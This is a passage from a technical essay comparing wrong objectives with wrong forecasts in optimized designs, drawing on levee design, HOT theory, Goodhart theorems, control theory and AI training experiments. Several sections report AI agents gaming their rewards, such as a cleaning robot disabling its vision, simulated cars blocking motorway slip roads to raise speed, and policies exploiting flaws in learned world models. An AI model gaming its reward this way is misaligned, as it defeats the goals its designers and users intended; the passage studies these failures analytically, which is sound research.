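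A designer with the right forecast can make the same error. One who knows that the chance of a flood is 5 percent but counts the loss as only 20 also gets an expected loss of 1. If a levee costs 2 a year and would prevent the whole loss, both designers will refuse to build it, although it is worth building. Someone who sees only their decisions cannot tell which designer has the wrong odds and which has the wrong values.

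CoinRun is an even closer match. Suppose one designer rewards the agent for touching the coin, and another rewards it for reaching the spot at the right-hand end where the coin always lies in training. The rewards are the same in every training level, so identical training runs produce identical agents. Both agents run past the coin in the test. Only the first designer wrote the correct reward, but this had no effect on what either agent learned. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that reward misspecification can produce failures that resemble goal misgeneralization when a designer's proxy works in training and fails elsewhere.

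Decision theorists know a version of this problem as state-dependent utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's probabilities and values from their choices, if the value of an outcome does not depend on which state of the world occurs. Robert Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and money would be worth twice as much to him if she lived. He will be indifferent between winning $100 if she lives and winning $200 if she dies. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two thirds.

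We can infer only the product of probability and value from the man's choices or the levee designers'. A designer might have built a low levee because they thought a flood was unlikely or because they thought it would not matter much.

The same question arises in reinforcement learning about an agent's rewards and its model of the environment. Suppose a designer assumes that a robot crossing a ledge will slip off 10 percent of the time, but the true chance is 30 percent. If a fall reduces future reward by 50 points, the designer overestimates the value of crossing by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from the reward for crossing would correct the error. But if the robot later learns to recover, so that a fall reduces future reward by only 20 points, the right correction becomes 4 points. Adjusting the reward can therefore compensate for wrong odds, but the right adjustment depends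 on what the robot does afterwards.

Researchers have also compared ways of protecting an agent against each error. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. It proves that preparing for the worst reward in a given set is equivalent to regularization, a common technique that adds a term to the objective to discourage certain policies.

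For example, suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the square root of the sum of the squared errors in these estimates is at most 0.5. An agent that always takes the first action may get as little as 0.5. An agent that takes each action half the time has an estimated average reward of 0.95 and a worst case of about 0.60, because the errors cannot be at their worst for both actions at once. In general, the worst case is the estimated reward minus a penalty that grows as the agent relies more on one action.

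This result, which *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates, assumes that the agent's model of the environment is correct, so by itself it does not connect the two errors. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine came closer in 2021 by proving that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing its task, gives some protection against changes in both the reward and the environment. One precaution can therefore help with both errors, but that doesn't show that the errors are the same. Spare capacity protects a power grid against both storms and sabotage, even though these are different threats.

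### Where the equivalence stops

The change of measure can turn a wrong forecast into a wrong loss, but many wrong losses do not correspond to any forecast. A forecasting error is equivalent to multiplying the losses of all designs under a given shock by the same factor. Suppose a high levee and a low one cost the same, and the designer expects losses of 8 with the high levee and 10 with the low one in any flood, but has left out 20 of damage that the high levee would cause on the opposite bank. The low levee is the better choice, but no change in the odds of floods would make the designer prefer it, because the designer expects a lower loss from the high levee in every flood.

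The cleaning robot that disables its vision is a similar case. It sees no mess, so it earns the full reward in every office. Training it in more offices, or in a more realistic mix of them, will not make cleaning a better way to earn that reward than disabling its vision, so the designer has to change the reward.

A second limit is that a multiplier cannot correct for shocks to which P gives no probability. If the assumed chance of a flood is 0.01 percent and the true chance is 5 percent, the multiplier is 500. But if the assumed chance is zero, the multiplier is undefined, and the flood adds nothing to the expected loss however large the designer makes its loss. In CoinRun, if 2 percent of training levels have random coins and all test levels do, a designer could give the random levels a weight of 50. If no training level has a random coin, the designer has no such levels to weight, which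 helps explain why going from none to 2 percent matters so much.

Some shocks are missing from the model. If a designer describes each shock by the height of the river, the model cannot represent a ship hitting the levee, so it includes neither a probability nor a loss for that event. The designer could add a "something else" category with a probability of 1 percent, but would still not know what loss to assign to it or which design would reduce that loss.

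Objectives can have the same gap. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase but may not be able to list every other kind of damage it might do. The objective treats anything it leaves out as harmless. When a designer has not thought of an event, it makes little sense to ask whether the odds or the values are wrong.

The most practical difference between wrong goals and wrong forecasts is how people correct them. Suppose floods in different years are independent. If the yearly chance of a flood is 5 percent, the chance of at least four floods in a century is 74 percent. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the chance of at least four is less than 2 percent. A designer who assumed 1 percent and finds four floods in a century of records therefore has good reason to change the forecast. But no number of floods will show whether a drowned person should count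 as a loss of 20 or 100. That requires a judgement, usually from the people who live behind the levee or from someone who represents them.

The two CoinRun designers also need different remedies, even though their agents are identical. If both add levels with randomly placed coins, the agent that earns points for the coin will learn to look for it. The agent that earns points for reaching the right-hand end will keep going there, because doing so still earns points. Designers can therefore predict which repair will work by asking whether the goal or the forecast was wrong, but they cannot predict it from the agents' behaviour alone.

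Even so, P and L each depend on both observation and judgement. The loss function L combines facts about what a shock will do to a design with a judgement about how bad that would be. In the earlier levee example, L was too small because the town had grown from 100 houses to 600, and a survey would have corrected it. Records are little help in estimating P for very rare shocks. If the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 10,000, the probability of a century without one is 99 percent, and if the chance is 5 in 10,000, the probability is still 95 percent. A designer choosing between these figures will depend on physical models and expert judgement.

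The remedies for AI agents are also less settled than the taxonomies may suggest. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization and specification gaming separately for agents based on language models. It discusses process reward models, which score the individual steps of an agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. Most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics, where an evaluator can check each step. According to the paper, this evidence does not show that they can detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective throughout a long task.

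### The dispute over "proxy failure"

Psychologists, economists and biologists have also argued about how much a single name should cover. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) compare how measures fail in fields including education, machine learning and ecology, and ask whether these cases share a mechanism or only look alike. In one of their examples, the authorities in colonial Hanoi paid rat catchers for each tail, and tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, presumably because the catchers had left them alive to breed.

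John and colleagues argue that the cases do share a mechanism, which they call proxy failure. Whenever people or natural processes reward or select something by an imperfect measure, the resulting pressure tends to push the measure away from the goal. They do not claim that the measure always becomes useless, and they explain in a University of Bonn account of the work (2023) that much of it concerns the mechanisms that limit the failure.

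This definition covers only part of what happens to tuned designs. A designer who searches for the lowest expected loss under P selects designs by an imperfect measure, as the definition requires. But the search creates no pressure that changes how the river floods, so a flood pattern that changes for other reasons is not a proxy failure in this sense. The definition also does not distinguish measures that are imperfect because of wrong odds from those with wrong values.

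Several of the commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the article questioned its scope. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) wants a broader theory. He argues that proxy failure is a feature of all systems that adjust their behaviour, and that whether a proxy fails depends on how widely one looks at the system. The rat catchers' bounty, for instance, failed as a measure of pest control but succeeded as a source of income for the catchers. Pernu also considers it misleading to describe such different systems in terms of "goals" and "agents".

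According to another commentary, the theory fits drug discovery aimed at a single biological target but may not extend easily to other methods that study complex systems through their parts, because it is hard to find the pressure that makes the measure diverge from the goal.

One commentator also disputed the Hanoi example, arguing that the count of dead rats was part of an exploitative attempt to build an ideal France in Asia rather than a faulty proxy. If so, a better way of counting rats would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the authorities' goal.

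Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) were more favourable in *Proxy failures in practice*, where they used examples from the sociology of science to argue that the idea can sharpen applied research if people use it carefully. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) replied to the commentaries in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, and the exchange ended without an agreed boundary for the term.

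Failures can share a common name and still be separated by cause. *Building less-flawed metrics* groups metric failures under four causes: a lack of suitable data, an imperfect correlation with the goal, incentives that distort behaviour, and confusion about the goal itself. If a hospital tracks waiting times because it has no data on recovery, it needs to collect that data. But more data will not settle whether short waits matter more than good recoveries, so a hospital that is unsure about this needs to decide which goal matters more.

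## Does tuning open the gap, or does the change in the world?

Whatever name a failure gets, a calculation can show what tuning and a changed world each contribute to it. The formula for the gap multiplies each shock's change in probability, Q(x) − P(x), by the design's loss under that shock, and adds up the results. The gap is zero if Q equals P, and also if the design loses the same amount under every shock, because the changes in probability add up to zero. With only two shocks, A and B, the formula becomes

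gap = (increase in the probability of B) × (loss under B − loss under A)

For the tuned design in the earlier two-shock example, the gap is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Halving either factor halves the gap, and the gap is zero if either factor is zero, so one can't assign a percentage of it to tuning and the rest to the change in the world. The gap can also be negative. If B, which has a probability of 0.1 under P, never happens, the same design does better than planned by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

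With more than two shocks, it also matters which ones become more common. The formula can be rewritten as

gap = ρ × SD(Q/P) × SD(L)

where SD is the standard deviation across shocks and ρ is the correlation between the loss L and the ratio Q/P, all calculated with the probabilities in P. SD(Q/P) measures how much the world differs from the forecast, and SD(L) measures how unevenly the design is protected. The correlation is positive if the shocks that became more common are mostly the ones the design handles badly. Tuning makes this likely, because it leaves the least protection against the shocks that P calls rare, and those have the most room to become more common.

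### Four shocks and a fixed amount of protection

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, give a model simple enough to separate the two factors exactly. A designer divides a fixed resource among several kinds of shock. Shock i has probability pᵢ and receives a share rᵢ, and a larger share means a smaller loss. The designer minimizes the expected loss, Σ pᵢ L(rᵢ), where

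L(r) = −c log r if β = 0

L(r) = (c/β)(r^(−β) − 1) if β is greater than 0

The number β sets how quickly losses grow as protection gets thinner, and c sets the units. At the best allocation, a little more resource would reduce expected loss by the same amount wherever the designer added it, so each shock's share is proportional to p^(1/(1+β)). Doyle and Carlson use β = 0 for data compression, 1 for the layout of websites and 2 for forest fires. If one shock is 16 times less likely than another, it gets a sixteenth of the other's share when β = 0, a quarter when β = 1 and about two fifths when β = 2.

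Data compression is the easiest case to check by hand. The "shocks" are the symbols in a message, and the loss is the number of bits needed to send each one. Short code words are scarce because no code word may be the beginning of another. A word of n bits uses up a share of 2^(−n) of the possible code words, so giving symbol A the word 0 uses up half of them. A symbol with share r therefore has a loss of −log₂ r bits.

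Suppose P gives symbols A, B, C and D probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The untuned code uses two bits for each. The best code under P is 0, 10, 110 and 111, which uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits and averages 1.75. Now let the shares be proportional to p^t, where t runs from 0 (the design ignores P) to 1 (it is fully tuned). At t = 1/2 the losses are about 1.44, 1.94, 2.44 and 2.44 bits, ignoring the fact that real code words have whole numbers of bits.

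The table compares these designs in two worlds. In the milder one, Q is proportional to the square root of P, so the symbols have probabilities of about 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. In the other, Q is P reversed, so D is the most common symbol and A and B are the rarest.

| Tuning t | Loss under P (the proxy) | True loss if Q is proportional to √P | True loss if Q is P reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
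| 1/2 | 1.81 | 1.94 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.63 |

In the milder world, the proxy keeps improving as tuning increases, but the true loss first falls and then rises, which is a Goodhart curve. The first half of the tuning improves the proxy by 0.19 and the true loss by 0.06. The second half improves the proxy by another 0.06 but cancels the whole improvement in the true loss. In the reversed world, tuning raises the true loss from the start.

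The gap follows a simple rule in this family of designs:

gap(t) = t × gap(1)

In the milder world the gap is 0, 0.125 and 0.25 at the three levels of tuning, and in the reversed world it is 0, 0.44 and 0.875. So the gap grows in proportion to tuning, and the difference between Q and P determines how fast it grows.

A design can improve even as the gap grows, because the planned loss falls at the same time. Whether tuning helps depends on the true loss of the fully tuned design. If that loss is 1.75 or less, tuning all the way is better than stopping earlier. If it is between 1.75 and 2.25, some tuning helps but full tuning goes too far. If it is 2.25 or more, any tuning does harm. The fully tuned design would lose 2.25 if all four symbols were equally common.

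The same pattern appears with the loss function for forest fires (β = 2), where the fully tuned shares are proportional to p^(1/3). With c = 1, the true loss in the milder world is 7.50 for the untuned design, 7.27 for the half-tuned design and 7.50 for the fully tuned design. In the reversed world, the losses are 7.50, 8.41 and 9.82, in the same order.

### Was there a good relation to collapse?

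Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect requires a statistical relationship that optimization destroys. They don't specify which designs count as ordinary, but one natural choice in the four-shock model is to divide the resource at random, with every possible split equally likely. Across these random designs, the correlation between loss under P and true loss is 0.94 in the milder world, so someone who had looked only at them would have good reason to trust the proxy. In the reversed world the correlation is only 0.09, so the proxy was almost useless before anyone optimized it.

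The relationship fails near the best design under P because the proxy is flat there. If the designer moves one percentage point of the resource from A to D in the fully tuned design, the loss under P rises by only 0.0007, but the true loss in the milder world falls by 0.0097, about 14 times as much. The correlation between the two losses falls towards zero among designs very close to the best one under P. This happens whenever the losses vary smoothly and a small change to the tuned design could reduce the true loss.

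The failure in the milder world therefore fits the definition well. The forecast was wrong in both worlds, but in the reversed world there was no good relationship for optimization to destroy, so "a bad forecast" describes that failure better. How bad it looks depends on the baseline. The design tuned to the reversed forecast has a true loss of 2.63, which is a failure compared with equal shares but no worse than the average of 2.64 for random splits in either world.

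The forest with western and eastern halves is a less clear case. Tuning made its expected fire about four times as large when the sparks fell evenly, but this comparison covers only two layouts, so it can't show whether there was a good relationship between the two losses among other layouts.

### Measuring the cost of the wrong forecast

In the coding case, the cost of having the wrong forecast equals a standard quantity in information theory. The best possible code for Q has shares equal to Q. The extra loss of any other design r is

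R_Q(r) − R_Q(Q) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/r(x)]

The right-hand side is the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) of Q with respect to r. It is zero if r equals Q and positive otherwise. For the fully tuned design, r equals P, so the extra loss is the relative entropy of the true distribution Q with respect to the assumed distribution P.

So full tuning beats equal shares exactly when Q is closer to P than to an even distribution, measured by relative entropy. In the milder world, both distances are 0.063 bits, so the fully tuned and untuned codes tie at 2.00. In the reversed world, Q is 0.875 bits from P but only 0.25 bits from an even distribution, so equal shares do much better.

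Relative entropy also shows how much of the gap comes from the wrong forecast and how much from a harder world. In the reversed world, a designer who knew Q could still achieve an average of 1.75 bits, so the whole gap of 0.875 bits comes from the wrong forecast. In the milder world, the probabilities are more even, and the best code needs an average of 1.94 bits. Only 0.063 of the 0.25-bit gap comes from the wrong forecast, and the other 0.187 would have remained with a perfect forecast.

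These distances depend on the whole of Q, which the designer does not know. If the designer knows nothing about Q, equal shares give the lowest worst-case loss. Their loss is always 2, while any other split gives some symbol less than a quarter of the resource and loses more than 2 if only that symbol occurs. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* states more generally that when the designer knows only that Q belongs to a certain set, the design with the lowest worst-case loss is the one tuned to the most even (highest-entropy) distribution in that set.

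Partial tuning can have the same justification. Suppose the designer thinks P is roughly right and assumes only that the fully tuned code would average no more than 2 bits. The most even distribution satisfying this condition is proportional to √P. The half-tuned design then guarantees a loss of at most 1.94, and no other design can guarantee a loss that low. So a designer can have a reason to stop early even without testing the design on new data.

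Doyle and Carlson also say that wrong probabilities can misallocate resources, sometimes disastrously, and that the danger is greatest for shocks assumed to be unlikely, because those receive little protection. They put the maximum loss from such errors at about the size of the largest event. In the four-shock example, the worst possible Q contains only the symbols C and D. The expected loss is then 2 for the untuned design, 2.44 for the half-tuned one and 3 for the fully tuned one, even though the fully tuned design does best under P.

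### An optimal controller with the wrong gain

So far, the only error has been in the probabilities. But in 1978, about two decades before he and Carlson proposed HOT, Doyle published a control problem in which an optimal design can fail even when its designer has every probability right. The problem uses linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method for keeping a system steady despite random disturbances. An estimator infers the system's state from noisy measurements, and a controller acts on that estimate. The method assumes that disturbances and measurement noise follow bell curves of known width, and minimizes an average of squared errors and squared control effort.

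The controller's gain, f, sets how strongly the controller reacts, and the estimator's gain, g, sets how strongly the estimator corrects its estimate after a measurement. The designer's choice of f rises as they care more about accuracy and less about control effort, while g rises with the assumed strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. In Doyle's example, neither gain can be below 4.

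Now suppose the real system responds m times as strongly to control as the designer assumed, perhaps because a motor is slightly more powerful than its specification. The system can be stable only if

1 − (f + g − 4)/(2fg) < m < 1 + 1/(fg)

| Both gains | Lowest m | Highest m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.0625 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

With both gains at 10, a motor 1 percent stronger than expected is enough to make the errors grow without limit. Raising the gains further can make the tolerable error in motor strength arbitrarily small. Doyle concluded that LQG control has no guaranteed margin for such errors, and that engineers have to test the margins of each design.

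The design becomes fragile when it has to rely on an estimator, which predicts the system's behaviour using a model in which m is exactly 1. High gain alone does not cause the fragility. If the controller could measure both of the system's variables exactly, it would need no estimator, and the system would be stable for any m above 2/f. Raising f would then widen the range of stable m, because the lower limit would fall from 0.5 at f = 4 to 0.2 at f = 10 and there would be no upper limit.

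The original gap formula misses this kind of failure, because it assumes that the designer has calculated the losses correctly. If L is the loss in the designer's model and L* is the actual loss, the full gap is

gap(d) = Σₓ [Q(x) − P(x)] L(d, x) + Σₓ Q(x) [L*(d, x) − L(d, x)]

In Doyle's example the disturbances are exactly as expected, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is unbounded once the system is unstable. One could instead treat m as part of the shock and place the error in the forecast, since P wrongly gives m = 1 a probability of 100 percent. But reweighting P cannot correct this error, because P gives every other value of m a probability of zero.

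As a remedy, Doyle suggested tuning the estimator to a P that the designer knows is false because it includes noise the real system doesn't have. This makes the estimates less accurate, but it can make the system much more tolerant. In one numerical version of the example, the designer assumes an extremely strong disturbance that enters only where the control signal does, and the system then remains stable for any m between about 0.47 and 167.

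### What the tail theorems say

The four-shock model shows how a Goodhart curve can arise, but its losses are small. Several mathematical results give conditions under which optimizing a proxy becomes useless or seriously harmful. Some come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who model the measure as M = G + ξ. If M is −R_P and G is −R_Q, the discrepancy ξ is the gap, so their theorems concern how the gap varies from one design to another, and in particular how often it is extremely large.

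A small example shows why these extremes matter. Suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and the other half have a true value of 0. Someone measures each option with some error and keeps only those that score above a threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 87 percent of the options that score at least 2 are good, and 99 percent of those that score at least 5. If the errors instead follow a power law, with a 1 in x² chance of an error of at least x for any x above 1, 80 percent of the options that score at least 2 are good. That falls to 55 percent for scores of at least 10 and 50.5 percent for scores of at least 100, which is almost the same as the 50 percent expected with no selection.

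Under the bell curve, an error of 5 is much rarer than an error of 4, so a good option is much more likely than a bad one to reach a score of 5. Under the power law, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a good option has almost no advantage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the selected options returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have a very light tail and true value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options rises without limit.

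Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that selection ends up achieving nothing. If error is independent of value, selection can't do worse than that on average, because a good option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a bad one. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong Goodhart's law, further selection loses value that earlier selection had gained. In one of their examples, where value and error both follow power laws, this loss begins only when someone selects about one option in 4 million. If value has the heavier tail, the loss never occurs, and the measure becomes an excellent guide to the best options.

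When the goal and the error depend on each other, the tails of their distributions no longer determine the outcome on their own. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* first considers normal distributions. The expected goal among the selected options then rises in proportion to the threshold, at a rate of Cov(G, M)/Var(M), which is the slope of the ordinary regression of the goal G on the measure M. If the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the rate is 0.80 when they are unrelated, 0.73 when their covariance is 0.2 and 0.94 when it is −0.2. As the threshold rises, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options still goes to zero, but the goal keeps improving. The paper calls this the benign case.

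In the paper's second example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 before selection and about 1/m^(b−1) after selection at a high threshold m, where a higher b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, the average falls to about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail therefore does more harm here, which reverses the usual rule. The paper concludes that how the goal and the error are linked can matter as much as how often large errors occur.

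### Whether the theorems transfer to tuned designs

The power laws in these theorems and in HOT describe different things. The theorems concern errors across many options, while HOT's power law describes the losses of one design across many shocks. In a table with a row for each design and a column for each shock, HOT's power law appears along a single row. Finding the discrepancies in the theorems requires calculating the gap for each row and then comparing the rows. Even if every design had a power law of losses, the proxy would rank them perfectly if they all had the same gap.

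In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) claim that their reasoning about the difference between an AI system's training objective and its developer's goal also applies to the difference between the data a model is trained on and the conditions it meets. They accept that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. They also argue that nobody can find the point where optimization becomes harmful in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal or find out how its tail compares with the error's.

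That last argument is weaker for tuned designs. A levee designer can write the goal down as the expected loss under Q, where only Q is unknown. Each new flood gives some information about Q, though for rare floods this information accumulates very slowly. The argument from unknowable goals therefore shouldn't carry over to tuned designs, even though the mathematics does.

The mathematics has its own difficulty, because the gap of a tuned design is not independent of the goal. Suppose losses are never negative, and no shock is more than k times as likely under Q as under P. Then for every design

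R_Q(d) ≤ k × R_P(d)

Searching for a low R_P therefore also limits R_Q. In the reversed four-shock world, the largest ratio is 4, so the fully tuned design could not have lost more than 4 × 1.75 = 7, and it lost 2.63. An independent error with a heavy tail has no such limit. Tuning can cause unlimited harm only if P assigns zero probability to a shock that can happen, or understates the probabilities of an infinite series of shocks by ever larger factors.

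El-Mhamdi and Hoang admit that independence probably fails when developers test an algorithm on fixed data and then deploy it where conditions differ, so that their theorems do not apply. They point out that the test score may have no long upper tail. A very large discrepancy would then mean that the algorithm does very badly after deployment, and the result would depend mainly on how often candidate algorithms do that badly.

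El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated such a case, in which a recommendation algorithm chooses content for a user whose tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, but the measure underestimates how strongly past content shifts the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The algorithm with the best measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another candidate scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence about real systems. But it does show that a wrong model of the environment can produce an extreme Goodhart effect even when the objective is correct, since the only error in the simulation is in the model of the user.

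### When a power law of losses does matter

HOT's power law matters instead for how sensitive a single design is to small changes in the world. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average even when its relative entropy to the first is arbitrarily small. If the tail is light, a small relative entropy allows only a small change in the average. They use the result to study language model rewards, but it applies equally to the losses of one design, with P as the original distribution and Q as the changed one.

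In a hypothetical forest where every fire burns at least one tree and, as in the continuous HOT model, the chance that a fire burns at least s trees is s^(−3/2), the average fire burns 3 trees. The chance that a fire burns at least 10,000 trees is one in a million, and such fires burn 30,000 trees on average. If their chance rises to one in 10,000, the average fire size nearly doubles, to almost 6 trees. The relative entropy of this change is only about 0.0005 bits. A designer who watched the next 1,000 fires would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none of these large fires, and so of seeing no sign that the forecast was wrong.

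If fire sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, a change with that relative entropy could raise the average by at most about 3 percent. In the untuned forest, every fire burns the same number of trees, so changing where the sparks fall could not raise the average.

This sensitivity also makes one common precaution difficult to use. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes how a designer can prepare for the worst expected loss among all distributions within a chosen relative entropy of an estimated one. It compares this with risk-sensitive control, where an imaginary adversary can change the disturbances but incurs a penalty equal to the relative entropy of the change. According to *What's in a ball?* (2015), if losses follow a power law, or even the less extreme lognormal distribution, the worst expected loss is infinite however small the limit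 on relative entropy. It calls this analysis too pessimistic unless one accepts that the true expected loss might be infinite.

Real losses have a limit, since a fire can't burn more trees than the forest contains. In the example, the change in the world moved about 0.01 percent of the probability to very large fires. If a fire could burn at most 1,000 trees, moving the same probability could add at most 0.1 trees to the average, compared with almost 3 in the unlimited forest. The size of the largest possible event therefore limits how much harm a small, almost undetectable change in Q can do.

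A designer can reduce that size deliberately. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* reports that a risk-averse objective sharply cuts off the largest events in Doyle and Carlson's resource model, as it does in the forest. But it warns that average performance could fall by more in the resource model than in the forest, where moderate risk aversion lowered it by a fraction of a percentage point.

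## Do wrong rewards and wrong environment models fail alike in trained AI systems?

In the four-shock calculation, a wrong forecast alone made true performance rise and then fall. Researchers have looked for similar patterns in trained AI systems, where they can choose whether the reward or the environment model is wrong. In some experiments, the reward differs from the goal. In others, the reward is right, but the system trains in a simulator or learned model that differs from the environment where it will work. If both errors produce the same effect, true performance should respond to optimization pressure in the same way in both cases, and the same precautions should help.

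### Language models and a learned reward

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize a language model's answers for a high score. Checking the answers with real people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

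They optimized answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the answers from those of the original model by relative entropy, and wrote d for its square root. The change in the gold score fitted these curves:

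Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α governs the early gains and β how quickly further optimization erodes them. The gold score first rises and then falls in both cases. With best-of-n, it returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, and with reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

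The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimized answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger language model did not make the problem worse, although the researchers compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance in both, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

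This experiment is more like a wrong forecast than it first appears, because every label was correct by the gold standard and the proxies failed by generalizing badly from a limited sample. As the paper notes, the experiment leaves out a second problem, which is that people's labels may not match what they want.

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. They created proxies by mixing each true reward with a second random reward in different proportions, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. They counted any fall from an earlier peak, even if the final policy was still much better than the starting one.

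Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, increasing the proxy reward at first increases the true reward too. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to continue along that face, which may lower the true reward.

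Their stopping rule assumes that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. For θ = 30 degrees, the limit is half the maximum. At that limit, the path runs 60 degrees from the proxy's direction. A true reward 30 degrees from the proxy on the other side would be at a right angle to the path, and it would fall if the path turned any further from the proxy.

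The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It guards against drops under many rewards other than the true one, so it often stops training when more would have helped. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates θ.

### A proxy that correlates with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This test is stricter than Karwowski and colleagues', which only requires the optimized policy's true reward to fall below its own peak.

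In one simulation, a few automated cars help control traffic. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized for speed, the automated cars blocked the slip roads onto the motorway, so the cars already on it moved freely but the others could not join.

They found reward hacking in all five environments they tested. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

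| Environment | Reference policy | Optimized for the proxy | Optimized with a distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin for diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Laidlaw and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate reward hacking, so five out of five is not an estimate of how common it is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases a robust optimization method on their definition.

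### The right reward in a faulty simulator

Training a robot in simulation is cheaper and safer than letting it fail in a laboratory, but no simulator is exact. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an effect they call simulation optimization bias. If J is a policy's average performance over all physical conditions and Ĵₙ is its average over n simulated ones, then

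bias = E[max Ĵₙ] − max J

where each maximum is over all policies. The bias is never negative.

For example, suppose a robot has to balance balls, half of them heavy and half light. One policy scores 1 with heavy balls and 0 with light ones, a second does the reverse, and a cautious third scores 0.6 with both. If the designer trains the robot with one randomly chosen ball, the best simulated score is always 1, but the policy chosen averages 0.5 in use. The best possible average is 0.6, from the cautious policy, so the bias in the simulated score is 0.4. With four random balls, the best simulated score averages 0.725 and the bias falls to 0.125.

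This is the optimizer's curse applied to policies instead of levee designs. The formula assumes that the designer draws the simulated conditions from the right distribution. Muratore and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee this for a real robot, so a wrong P can cause a further gap between simulated and real performance.

They tested policies on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomly varied masses, friction and delays succeeded in most cases.

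The failures were severe, but Muratore and colleagues report real-world results only for the finished policies, so their results don't show whether more training in the single simulator made real performance worse or failed to improve it.

### Policies that exploit a learned environment

A world model is a model trained to predict how an environment will respond to actions. An agent can train inside it with little or no use of the real environment. *World Models* (2018) warned that such an agent can easily find a policy that looks good in the model but fails in reality, usually by reaching states unlike those in the model's training data. Researchers call this model exploitation. For example, if a model of a maze wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, training will favour routes through that wall.

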